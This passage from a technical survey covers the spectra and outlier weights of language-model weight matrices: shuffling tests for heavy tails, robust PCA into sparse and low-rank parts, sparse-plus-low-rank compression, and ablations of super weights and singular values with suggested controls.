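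Shuffling is also relevant to the older question of why many trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra. In these spectra, the density of large eigenvalues falls off roughly like a power, λ^(−α), instead of stopping at a bulk edge. Heavy-tailed entries can produce such a spectrum, but Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, argues that it usually comes from learned correlations between the weights, and that the entries themselves are generally not heavy-tailed unless the layer is overfit.

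*SETOL* shows a fully connected layer of the image classifier VGG16 whose spectrum loses its heavy tail when the entries are shuffled. The shuffled spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, and its largest eigenvalue is at the bulk edge. Shuffling doesn't change the values of the entries, so those values alone can't explain the tail in that layer.

This is a strong argument against very heavy tails in the entries, but a clean shuffled spectrum doesn't show that the entries are close to Gaussian. Independent entries with a tail exponent of 5 would usually produce no trap in a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, even though the largest would typically be about 50σ.

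A full shuffle can also remove a tail that correlations didn't cause. Suppose that all the entries are independent but some rows have much larger weights than others. Those rows produce large singular values, which disappear when the shuffle scatters the large weights over the whole matrix. Someone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the matrix contains learned correlations.

Randomly flipping the signs of the weights would show whether the tail of large singular values comes from correlations between weights or from their uneven sizes. The flips preserve the norm of every row and column but destroy the correlations, so a tail that remains comes from uneven sizes. If the tail also remains after shuffling the entries within each row, but not after shuffling them within each column, the unevenness is between rows.

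Martin separates trap counts from measurements of α because traps are counted in the shuffled matrix and α is measured on the original one. A trap can still distort the largest eigenvalues of the original matrix and pull the fitted α below 2, the value he associates with the best-trained layers. In the long MNIST run, the average α fell below 2 only after the first traps had appeared. An unusually low α is therefore a reason to look for large individual weights before attributing the tail to learned structure.

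## Splitting a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part

When a matrix contains both a few very large weights and learned patterns spread over many weights, the SVD can mix the two in the same singular vectors. Robust principal component analysis separates them by writing W as S + L, where S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and L has low rank (most of its singular values are zero). Keeping only the top singular values of W is simpler, but it shrinks any large weight that doesn't produce an outlying singular value of its own.

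### What truncation does to a hidden large weight

Truncating an SVD to rank r keeps the r largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The truncated matrix is U_rU_rᵀW, where the columns of U_r are the top r left singular vectors. A weight a in row i therefore contributes a(u₁[i]² + … + u_r[i]²) to its own position. Each singular vector has length one, so the sum in parentheses averages r/m over the m rows. By this argument, truncating a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix to rank 410 leaves, on average, about a tenth of an individual weight at its own position.

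This estimate is too low, because the weight also tilts the singular vectors towards its own row and column. If the kept pieces are strong, spread-out patterns, the fraction is closer to r/m + r/n. In pure noise the gap is wider. At low ranks, even a very small weight keeps about 2.6 times the estimated fraction, and larger weights keep more. The feedback equations behind the spike formula give

fraction kept = (2/π) ∫₀^φ sin²θ / (1 + t² − 2t cos θ) dθ,

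where t = a²/√(mn) with a in units of σ, and the smallest kept singular value s fixes φ through s² = m + n + 2√(mn) cos φ. Above the threshold of 82σ, where t exceeds 1, the spike adds a further 1 − 1/t².

| Weight | Rank 41 (1%) | Rank 410 (10%) | Rank 1,024 (25%) | Rank 2,048 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20σ | 3% | 24% | 49% | 77% |
| 50σ | 6% | 36% | 62% | 85% |
| 100σ | 61% | 77% | 87% | 95% |
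| 200σ | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Zagitov and colleagues needed a rank of at least 1,500 to recover the super weight of Llama-2-7B. If a matrix were pure noise except for one weight 50 times as large as the noise's standard deviation, a rank-1,500 approximation would keep about 75% of that weight's size.

### Robust principal component analysis

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, and Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, proposed the same way to find the two parts:

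minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = W.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. These sums replace the rank and the number of nonzero entries, which are too hard to minimise directly. The resulting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

No method can always recover the original parts. A matrix with one nonzero entry is sparse and also has rank one, so it could belong entirely to S or entirely to L. Candès and colleagues therefore require the singular vectors of L to be spread out. If L has rank r, U and V hold its singular vectors, and e_i is the unit vector along coordinate i, they require

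‖Uᵀe_i‖² ≤ μr/m for every row, ‖Vᵀe_j‖² ≤ μr/n for every column,

and no entry of UVᵀ larger than √(μr/(mn)). For a rank-one L with perfectly flat singular vectors, μ is 1. For a single weight in a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the third condition pushes μ up to mn, or 45 million.

The nonzero entries of S must not be concentrated either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of an S whose only nonzero column cancels the first column of L. The sum is then L with its first column set to zero, and we can't tell from it that S was there. Candès and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the nonzero entries are at random positions.

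Under these conditions, they prove that setting λ = 1/√n, where n is the longer side, recovers both parts exactly with high probability. The nonzero entries of S may fill a fixed fraction of the matrix and have any size. The rank of L can be at most a constant times m/(μ(log n)²). For the down-projection, m/(log n)² is about 47, but the proof doesn't specify the constant, so the result doesn't show whether a matrix with 50 learned patterns qualifies.

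Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a condition for recovery that doesn't assume S or L is random. Consider the matrices that are a sum of two parts, one with rows in the row space of L and one with columns in the column space of L. Let ξ be the largest absolute value an entry of such a matrix can have if the matrix's largest singular value is at most 1. Let κ be the largest singular value a matrix can have if its entries are at most 1 in absolute value and are nonzero only where S is nonzero. If ξκ is below 1/6, recovery works for a suitable λ.

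For one perfectly flat pattern in the down-projection, ξ is at most 1/√4,096 + 1/√11,008, or about 0.025. If no two large weights share a row or column, κ is 1, well within the limit. If k large weights share a row, κ is √k, so the guarantee covers up to 43 large weights in one row. A full row gives κ = 105, far outside the limit.

### What each structure costs

A structure tends to end up in the part where it would add less to the minimised sum. The table compares the two amounts for the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix with λ = 1/√11,008, or about 1/105. This comparison is only a heuristic because it treats each structure as if it were alone in the matrix.

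| Structure | Cost in L | Cost in S |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of size a | a | 0.0095a |
| Spread-out rank-one pattern of strength s | s | 41s |
| Row of Gaussian weights with length ℓ | ℓ | 0.80ℓ |
| Column of Gaussian weights with length ℓ | ℓ | 0.49ℓ |
| Gaussian noise in every entry | 409,000σ | 343,000σ |

The penalty for a single weight is about 105 times smaller in S than in L, and the penalty for a spread-out pattern is about 41 times smaller in L than in S, so the method should separate them clearly. A rogue row has almost the same penalty in both. Its penalty is slightly smaller in S here, but a λ only 26% larger would make it smaller in L. Whether a row appears in S or L may therefore reflect the choice of λ more than anything in the matrix.

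### Keeping rogue rows and columns whole

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, remove this ambiguity by replacing S with a matrix C that has only a few nonzero columns:

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ(‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + … + ‖c_n‖) subject to L + C = W.

Here c_j is column j of C, and its penalty depends only on its length. The method handles outlier rows when applied to the transpose of W.

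Suppose L has rank r and its right singular vectors are spread out with parameter μ. The method then finds the column space of L and the outlying columns exactly, as long as no outlying column lies in that space and the outlying columns make up a share γ of all columns with γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr). With ten perfectly spread-out patterns, the guarantee covers up to 81 outlying columns among the 11,008 columns of the down-projection. Xu and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.048 for 81 columns. With that λ, the penalty for a rogue column is 21 times smaller in C than in L, and the penalty for a spread-out pattern is 4 times smaller in L than in C.

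Rotating all columns together doesn't affect the method, so for W_down it finds the same outlying hidden units whichever axes are used for the residual stream. A single large weight also puts its whole column in C, so the largest entry of each column in C still needs checking.

Szolnoky (2026), in *D-SLR*, shows that no row needs to be split between the sparse and low-rank parts. Once the analyst has chosen the outlier rows, the best approximation in squared error stores them exactly and applies an ordinary truncated SVD to the others. The same approach doesn't work for single weights, because setting one entry of the low-rank part L to zero generally raises its rank.

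Storing a row of the down-projection takes about 11,000 numbers, while adding a rank takes about 15,000. The saving is much greater in tall matrices such as embedding tables, which have one row per token. When Szolnoky compressed the embedding table of Gemma 3 270M to half its parameters, D-SLR changed about a tenth as many of the model's predictions as truncated SVD did. Outlier Pursuit's approximation error was close to D-SLR's at most sizes, but it took about 70 minutes to run, while D-SLR took one. The stored rows are the ones that fit the shared patterns worst, which are not necessarily the longest.

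### Noise fits neither part

In the exact version of robust principal component analysis, any noise must go into S or L. Suppose that a noise matrix N starts entirely in S. Moving a small rank-one piece of strength ε into L adds ε to the objective and can reduce it by up to 1.61ε, so the move can lower the objective overall. If N starts entirely in L, moving a small amount of a single entry into S lowers the objective for about a third of the entries. The minimizer therefore divides the noise between the two, giving an L of high rank and an S with many nonzero entries.

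Something similar happens with real weights. *SALAAD* (Ma, Bal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the attention and MLP matrices of two normally trained Llama models and measured the rank of L as the number of singular values needed to reach 99.9% of their sum.

| Model | Rank of L, as a share of the maximum | Zeros in S |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.6% | 81.6% |
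| Llama-type 1B trained towards a sparse plus low-rank form | 25.3% | 97.4% |

In a square matrix with the average values of the first model, storing L as two factors takes 97% as many numbers as the original matrix, and S takes another 32%, so the split doesn't save storage. The last row of the table is a check on the method, because Ma and colleagues knew the true parts of that model. The low-rank part had an average rank of 23.1% and the sparse part had 94.2% zeros, and the method came close to both figures. The poor results for the other two models therefore probably come from their weights, not the solver.

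In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) allow for noise by requiring only that the entries of W − L − S have a root sum of squares of at most δ. They prove that the error in L and S is then at most a constant times δ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that constant is about 73,000. Noise makes up most of a typical weight matrix, so this guarantee is too weak to be useful here.

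In practice, the analyst can minimise

½‖W − L − S‖²_F + τ(‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁),

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of squared entries. With S fixed, the best L comes from reducing every singular value of W − S by τ and dropping those below τ. With L fixed, the best S comes from doing the same to the entries of W − L with a threshold of τλ. Setting τ to the bulk edge of 169σ keeps ordinary noise out of L. But with λ = 1/√11,008 the threshold for entries is only 1.6σ, so about 11% of the noise entries would end up in S. Raising λ to 0.041 moves that threshold to 7σ. A rogue row then costs 3.5 times its length in S, so it goes to L.

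The solution shrinks the entries of S and the singular values of L by their thresholds, so the analyst should read the actual sizes from W. *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) describes a simpler method, which moves the largest weights, a fixed percentage of the total, into S and computes an SVD of the rest. For finding outliers, a cutoff of 7σ is better than a percentage, because a percentage selects some weights even in pure noise.

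### Compressing language models with both parts

Several recent compression methods for language models replace W with a sparse matrix S and a low-rank matrix L. *HASSLE-free* (Makni, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) points out that classical solvers can't handle the largest matrices, such as a down-projection in Llama-3-405B with more than 800 million weights. Its method alternates between improving S with L fixed and improving L with S fixed, and minimises the error in the layer's output on sample text rather than the error in the weights.

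In *3BASiL*, Makni, Meng and Mazumder (2026) compared different mixtures of sparse and low-rank parts on Llama-3-8B, each with half as many parameters as the original. The sparse part keeps a fixed number of every eight consecutive weights, and the low-rank part uses the rest of the parameter budget, which determines the ranks in the table. The final column gives perplexity after they tuned both parts to match the output of each transformer layer.

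| Weights kept in S | Rank of L in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Perplexity | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 (the ALPS pruning method) | 0 | 11.17 | 9.15 |
| 3 of 8 | 256 | 9.29 | 8.69 |
| 2 of 8 | 512 | 10.64 | 9.50 |
| Original model | – | 6.14 | – |

A small low-rank part helps, but enlarging it at the expense of the sparse part S makes the model worse. In the best mixture, S holds 37.5% of the weights, which is too many for S to be a list of outliers. If a method kept the largest 37.5% of Gaussian weights by magnitude, it would include every weight above about 0.9σ.

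Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization*, found a different mixture. They start with robust principal component analysis, then use sample text to choose which singular values and sparse entries to keep. At half the original size, S held only about 15% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining parameters would allow a rank of about 700 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Their method can put the sparse weights anywhere, while the fixed pattern in the previous experiment spreads them evenly. The best mixture therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and it doesn't measure how much of each structure the weights contain.

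They also compared their method with three that use only low-rank matrices. On LLaMA-7B, its perplexity was 6.39 at 40% compression and 7.06 at 60%, while the best of the other three reached 8.48 and 14.71. We would expect this if truncation damages important large weights, but S also holds many ordinary weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outliers. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, keeping only S or only L made performance collapse.

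According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), a method called OATS scales the weights by the size of their inputs before splitting them, to preserve outlier features. *SVDQuant* (2024), a method for storing diffusion models in 4 bits, uses low-rank components to absorb outliers. Low-rank components can store outliers compactly when the outliers share a few rows, columns or directions. Scattered large weights take up much more space this way, because in a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix each one would need its own rank-one piece of about 15,000 numbers, compared with one number and its position in a sparse matrix.

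## Testing which outliers the model depends on

A model's output may depend little on a large weight or singular value and heavily on a modest one. The direct test is to remove the weight or singular value, run the model and measure how much worse the output gets. The damage depends on both the size of the removed part and how much signal passes through it, so one result means little unless it is compared with the results of similar removals elsewhere.

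### Removing one weight from Llama-7B

The table gives fuller results from Yu and colleagues' Llama-7B experiment, including perplexity on a second text collection, C4, and a test in which they restored the massive activation.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
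| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

The amount of weight removed can't explain the difference. Without the super weight, accuracy is close to the 29% that guessing would give. The damaged model also gives more probability to common words and punctuation. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and the probability of a comma rose tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

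The last row shows a test of whether the weight works only through the massive activation it creates. Restoring this activation at the layer where it first appears recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven task scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, restoring the activation recovered 31% of the loss. It undid only 10% of the increase in log perplexity, which is the average prediction error per token. Much of the damage must therefore have another cause, possibly the loss of the weight's effect on ordinary tokens, since the weight writes to the same stream coordinate for every token.

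Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors between 0 and 3. Llama-7B depends on this weight, but amplifying it changed the model's score on each of the seven tasks by at most 1.1 percentage points.

### Published positions and positions chosen by size

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal in ten models. In the five listed here, they zeroed positions that they attribute to Yu and colleagues.

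| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Accuracy, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The source of the three positions in Llama-3-8B is unclear, since the published directory lists no positions for that model.

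In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% and accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a large magnitude is not enough to make a weight a super weight. But no model had both kinds of test, so these five may still have super weights elsewhere.

One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probably does have super weights. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann compare the directions of the longest token vectors in different models and infer that Llama 3.1 was trained further from Llama 3. Llama-3-8B collapsed when three of its weights were removed, and super weights stayed in place during instruction tuning in the models Yu and colleagues checked. The search by size therefore probably picked the wrong weights in Llama-3.1. Zeroing the weights at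 Llama-3-8B's three positions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show whether the newer model depends on them too.

Size is just as poor a guide to which whole coordinates a model depends on. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, removed the activation channel with the highest magnitude from two models with nearly identical architectures. On a small set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words, fell from 83% to 0%, and the model kept repeating the same word.

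### How the input multiplies a weight's effect

Hidden unit j has activation a_j, so zeroing W_down[i, j] changes output coordinate i by exactly W_down[i, j]a_j. A weight of 5σ whose input is 1,000 times the typical activation has the same effect as a weight of 5,000σ with a typical input. Over a sample of text, the size of the change is

|W_down[i, j]| · ‖x_j‖,

where ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the sum of unit j's squared activations. The pruning method Wanda uses this product to decide which weights to remove, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, explains. A ranking by this product needs only a short run of the model, and it would put a super weight far above larger weights with ordinary inputs.

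The product can also affect every later layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports a magnitude of 1.2568 at coordinate 2533 of the first token's vector, about 260 times the average of 0.0048. According to Sun and colleagues in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, normalisation then turns all tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector. Attention heads can easily distinguish this vector, and many direct most of their attention to the tokens that have it, which are called attention sinks.

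Removal experiments support this chain of effects. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others instead of growing about a hundredfold, and the share of heads with a sink there fell from at least 85% to zero. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, removing the MLP from the layer where massive activations begin stopped them from persisting, though they still appeared briefly. Removing only the normalisation before that MLP left them in place. These experiments measured signals inside the models, so they explain how a super weight acts but not how much the output depends on it.

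### Training the largest weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues tried to adapt both OLMo models to a new task, ARC-Easy, by adjusting only these few important weights, but this failed in both models. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number | Accuracy, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
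| Largest weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The low-rank update (LoRA) adds a trainable rank-8 matrix to each frozen weight matrix. It succeeded even though it can change every entry, including the super weights. The two successful down-projection runs each used one random seed.

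Subramanian and colleagues describe the trained weights inconsistently, in one place as the largest by magnitude and in another as those at the positions listed in Yu and colleagues' directory. The directory lists only a few positions for each model, so nearly all of the 100 or more trained weights must have been chosen by size. The experiment therefore shows that training only the largest weights fails, but it is weaker evidence about super weights in particular.

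They explain the failure as a feedback loop, in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient and a large update. The last step is doubtful because they trained with AdamW, which can move a weight by roughly 0.04 over about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, whether its gradient is large or small. The trained weights moved by about 8%, or 0.017 for a weight of the average size they report. A simpler explanation is that unusually large inputs amplified these ordinary changes. Training random weights in the same columns as the largest ones would test this, since those weights receive the same inputs.

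### Weighting the matrix by its inputs before the SVD

An ordinary SVD treats all input directions as equally important. To include the inputs, put the activations from a sample of text into a matrix X, with one column per token. If W′ replaces W, the squared error in the layer's output is

‖WX − W′X‖²_F = tr((W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ), with C = XXᵀ.

If we factor C as SSᵀ, the error becomes ‖WS − W′S‖²_F, the squared Frobenius distance between WS and W′S. The best rank-r approximation therefore comes from truncating the SVD of WS and multiplying the result by S⁻¹. *SVD-LLM* (2024) uses this method, and *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives the same derivation. Dropping one singular value σ of WS causes an error of exactly σ².

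WS has the same singular values as WX, the layer's output. For W_down, this removes the need to balance the hidden units first, because rescaling a unit changes its activation and its column by reciprocal factors, which leaves their product the same. The choice of S affects the right singular vectors v_k but not the singular values or the left singular vectors, so it is better to look at Sv_k, the pattern of hidden activations that produces the output s_k u_k.

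A weight that is invisible in the SVD of W can dominate the SVD of WS. Take the 4,096 by 11,008 noise matrix again, with a weight of size a in row i and column j. Suppose for simplicity that C is diagonal, that ‖x_j‖ is D, and that the corresponding length for every other unit is 1. Then S multiplies column j by D and leaves the rest alone. In units of σ, the column's new length is

L = D√(a² + m),

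and by the earlier formula for a long column, the singular value it produces is

s = L√(1 + n/(L² − m)).

It rises above the bulk edge when L exceeds 104. For a weight of 50σ, whose column has length 81, this requires an input only 1.3 times the typical size. As D grows, the right singular vector concentrates on hidden unit j, and the left singular vector approaches the direction of the whole column. The large weight's coordinate then accounts for a²/(a² + m) of the left vector's squared length. The next table uses D = 10.

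| Largest weight in the column | Largest singular value of W | Largest singular value of WS | Share of the left vector on the weight's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 168.9 (bulk edge) | 649 | 0.02% |
| 20σ | 168.9 (bulk edge) | 679 | 9% |
| 50σ | 168.9 (bulk edge) | 819 | 38% |
| 100σ | 172.1 | 1,192 | 71% |

The first row shows that a column of ordinary weights also produces the top singular value if its input is large enough, and an input 1.63 times the typical size is enough for a spike. A spike in WS is therefore evidence of a strong output, and only the left singular vector shows whether one weight is responsible. Weighting can't make a weight stand out from its own column, because the same input multiplies every weight in it.

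The sample of text also matters, because massive activations occur mainly at the first token and a few others. If a unit's activation is 1,000 times the typical size at one token in a 2,048-token passage and ordinary at the rest, D is only 22. A sample that leaves out first tokens could miss the effect entirely.

*Zero Sum SVD* (2026) adds that a small error in a layer's output doesn't guarantee a small increase in the model's prediction error. Its method estimates how much each singular value of WS contributes to the prediction error and uses these estimates to decide which to remove. The equivalent test for a suspected outlier is to remove it and measure perplexity.

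### Singular directions that predict the jump in token length

*Demystifying Singular Defects* applies the SVD to a linear approximation of a whole layer. For a single token, attention reduces to multiplication by the value and output matrices. The nonlinear part of the MLP is harder, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the matrix F₁ that fits it best in the least-squares sense. If F₀ holds the normalisation gains, the MLP becomes

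F = W_down F₁F₀,

and with A for the attention block, the layer becomes I + A + F + FA.

In Llama-2-7B, the MLP in the second layer increases the average length of the first token's vector from 3.49 to 932. Wang and colleagues collected all token vectors longer than 500 from 1,000 passages and found that they point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. The second layer's top left singular vector is about 6 degrees from their average. In layer 31, which shrinks these vectors again, the angle is 2.9 degrees.

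The top right singular vector of F identifies the inputs that cause the jump. Of all the right singular vectors of F, only the top one produced a very long output vector when fed to the real MLP. Tokens in first position have a component of about 1.5 along this direction just before the MLP, while the same tokens in second position usually have a much smaller one.

This method never looks at individual coordinates. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors and the token vectors together, so the angles between them stay the same. It can succeed where an SVD of W_down finds nothing, because F includes the strength of each hidden unit's input. If w_j is column j of W_down and f_j is row j of F₁F₀, then

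F = w₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂ᵀ + … ,

and unit j contributes a piece of strength ‖w_j‖‖f_j‖. A large ‖f_j‖ does the same job here as a large D in WS. If one unit dominates, the top left singular vector points along its column, which contains the super weight.

The linear fit predicts the direction of the jump better than its size. Sun and colleagues describe these MLPs as quadratic amplifiers, in which doubling the input along the trigger direction roughly quadruples the output.

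Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the trigger direction by removing each token's component along it just before the second layer's MLP. The very long vectors disappeared, and the model produced random text. This test is the spectral counterpart of removing a super weight, but they didn't report perplexity or remove a random direction for comparison.

### Removing singular values by rank

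Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410m by size and split them into ten equal groups. They zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type and measured the increase in perplexity. Zeroing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projections, zeroing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than zeroing some of the middle groups.

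The amount removed can't explain that result. In a noise matrix with the same shape as Pythia-410m's down-projection, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the sum of squares, and the largest tenth holds about 19%. Small singular values can therefore matter out of proportion to their size, and a search limited to spikes would miss them.

In BERT models fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the corresponding directions.

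A model can also depend on a matrix that was never trained. One experiment compared two image classifiers, one fully trained and one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. After singular values making up 80% of the total were removed from the first two layers, the fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had adapted to the details of the random matrices. If removing something damages a model, that is evidence that the model uses it, but not that training put it there.

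### Removals in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage and colleagues zeroed singular values above or below their cutoff in the attention matrices of several models. Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA.

| Model and matrices | Singular values zeroed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
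| Mistral-7B, all four types | 112,458 above the cutoff | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, all four types | 186,273 below | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, W_O | 47,676 below | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% | 81.2% → 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, W_V | 7,013 below | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |

They take the collapse of Mistral-7B as causal evidence that the singular values above the cutoff carry most of the learned structure. But the cutoff is probably too low, as the section on the bulk edge explains, so the removed values may include much of the noise bulk. In Mistral-7B's query matrices, they made up 37% of the singular values and 87.5% of the energy (the sum of squares). Removing that much from a matrix would probably stop it from working whether or not the spikes carry most of the learned structure.

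The comparison removals zeroed the same number of singular values, but not the same amount of energy. In Llama-2-7B's query matrices, the randomly chosen values below the cutoff held only about 7% of the energy. The two kinds of removal also used different models. A fairer test would zero only the few singular values well above a corrected edge, and compare the effect with that of zeroing bulk values of the same total energy in the same model.

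The value matrices of Llama-3-8B are an exception. Removing about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each layer reduced the energy by only about 15%, yet accuracy on MMLU fell to chance level. Each value head in this model serves four query heads, which may make these matrices more sensitive. Dewage and colleagues tested only one random choice of singular values, so the test is worth repeating with several.

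They also zeroed individual weights above 4σ in Llama-3-8B. Removing 883,337 query weights lowered MMLU by 17.2 percentage points, removing 234,239 key weights lowered it by 21.8, and removing 98,866 value weights lowered it by 4.8. Removing key weights did the most damage per weight, but they did not remove random weights for comparison. The query weights make up 0.16% of their matrices but hold at least 2.6% of the energy. It would take about 14 million random query weights to hold that much energy.

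### Controls for a fair comparison

A basic control is a random change with the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes). It isn't enough by itself, because changes with equal norms can have very different effects on the layer's output. The table gives an example for a weight of 50σ in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, at a token where its hidden unit's activation is 1,000 times the typical size. All four changes in the table have a norm of about 50σ, and output changes are in units of σ times a typical activation.

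| Change to the matrix | Typical size of the output change |
|---|---|
| Zero the weight of 50σ | 50,000 |
| Zero 2,500 random ordinary weights that miss the column | 50 |
| Add a random rank-one matrix of strength 50σ | 480 |
| Zero 2,500 ordinary weights in the same column | 50,000 |

If the first change ruins the model and the next two do nothing, the large input may fully explain the damage. The control in the same column is more informative because it disturbs the output just as much but spreads the disturbance over 2,500 stream coordinates. If the control also ruins the model, the model depends on the hidden unit as a whole. If the control does little harm, the weight's particular stream coordinate matters.

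The same approach works for a singular value s_k. Removing it subtracts s_k u_k v_kᵀ from the matrix, so the control subtracts s_k pqᵀ, where p and q are random unit vectors. A second control subtracts the same random matrix, rescaled to change the layer's output on sample text as much as the real removal does. Each control needs several random draws, since a single draw may happen to change something the model depends on.

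A test should measure both perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, because removing outliers can affect them differently. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights multiplied perplexity by about 4,400 but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy by only 13 percentage points. A model that can no longer write a sentence can still rank four given answers fairly well. The effect can also vary widely between multiple-choice tests. The value-matrix removal in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on MMLU but by only 3 on PIQA.
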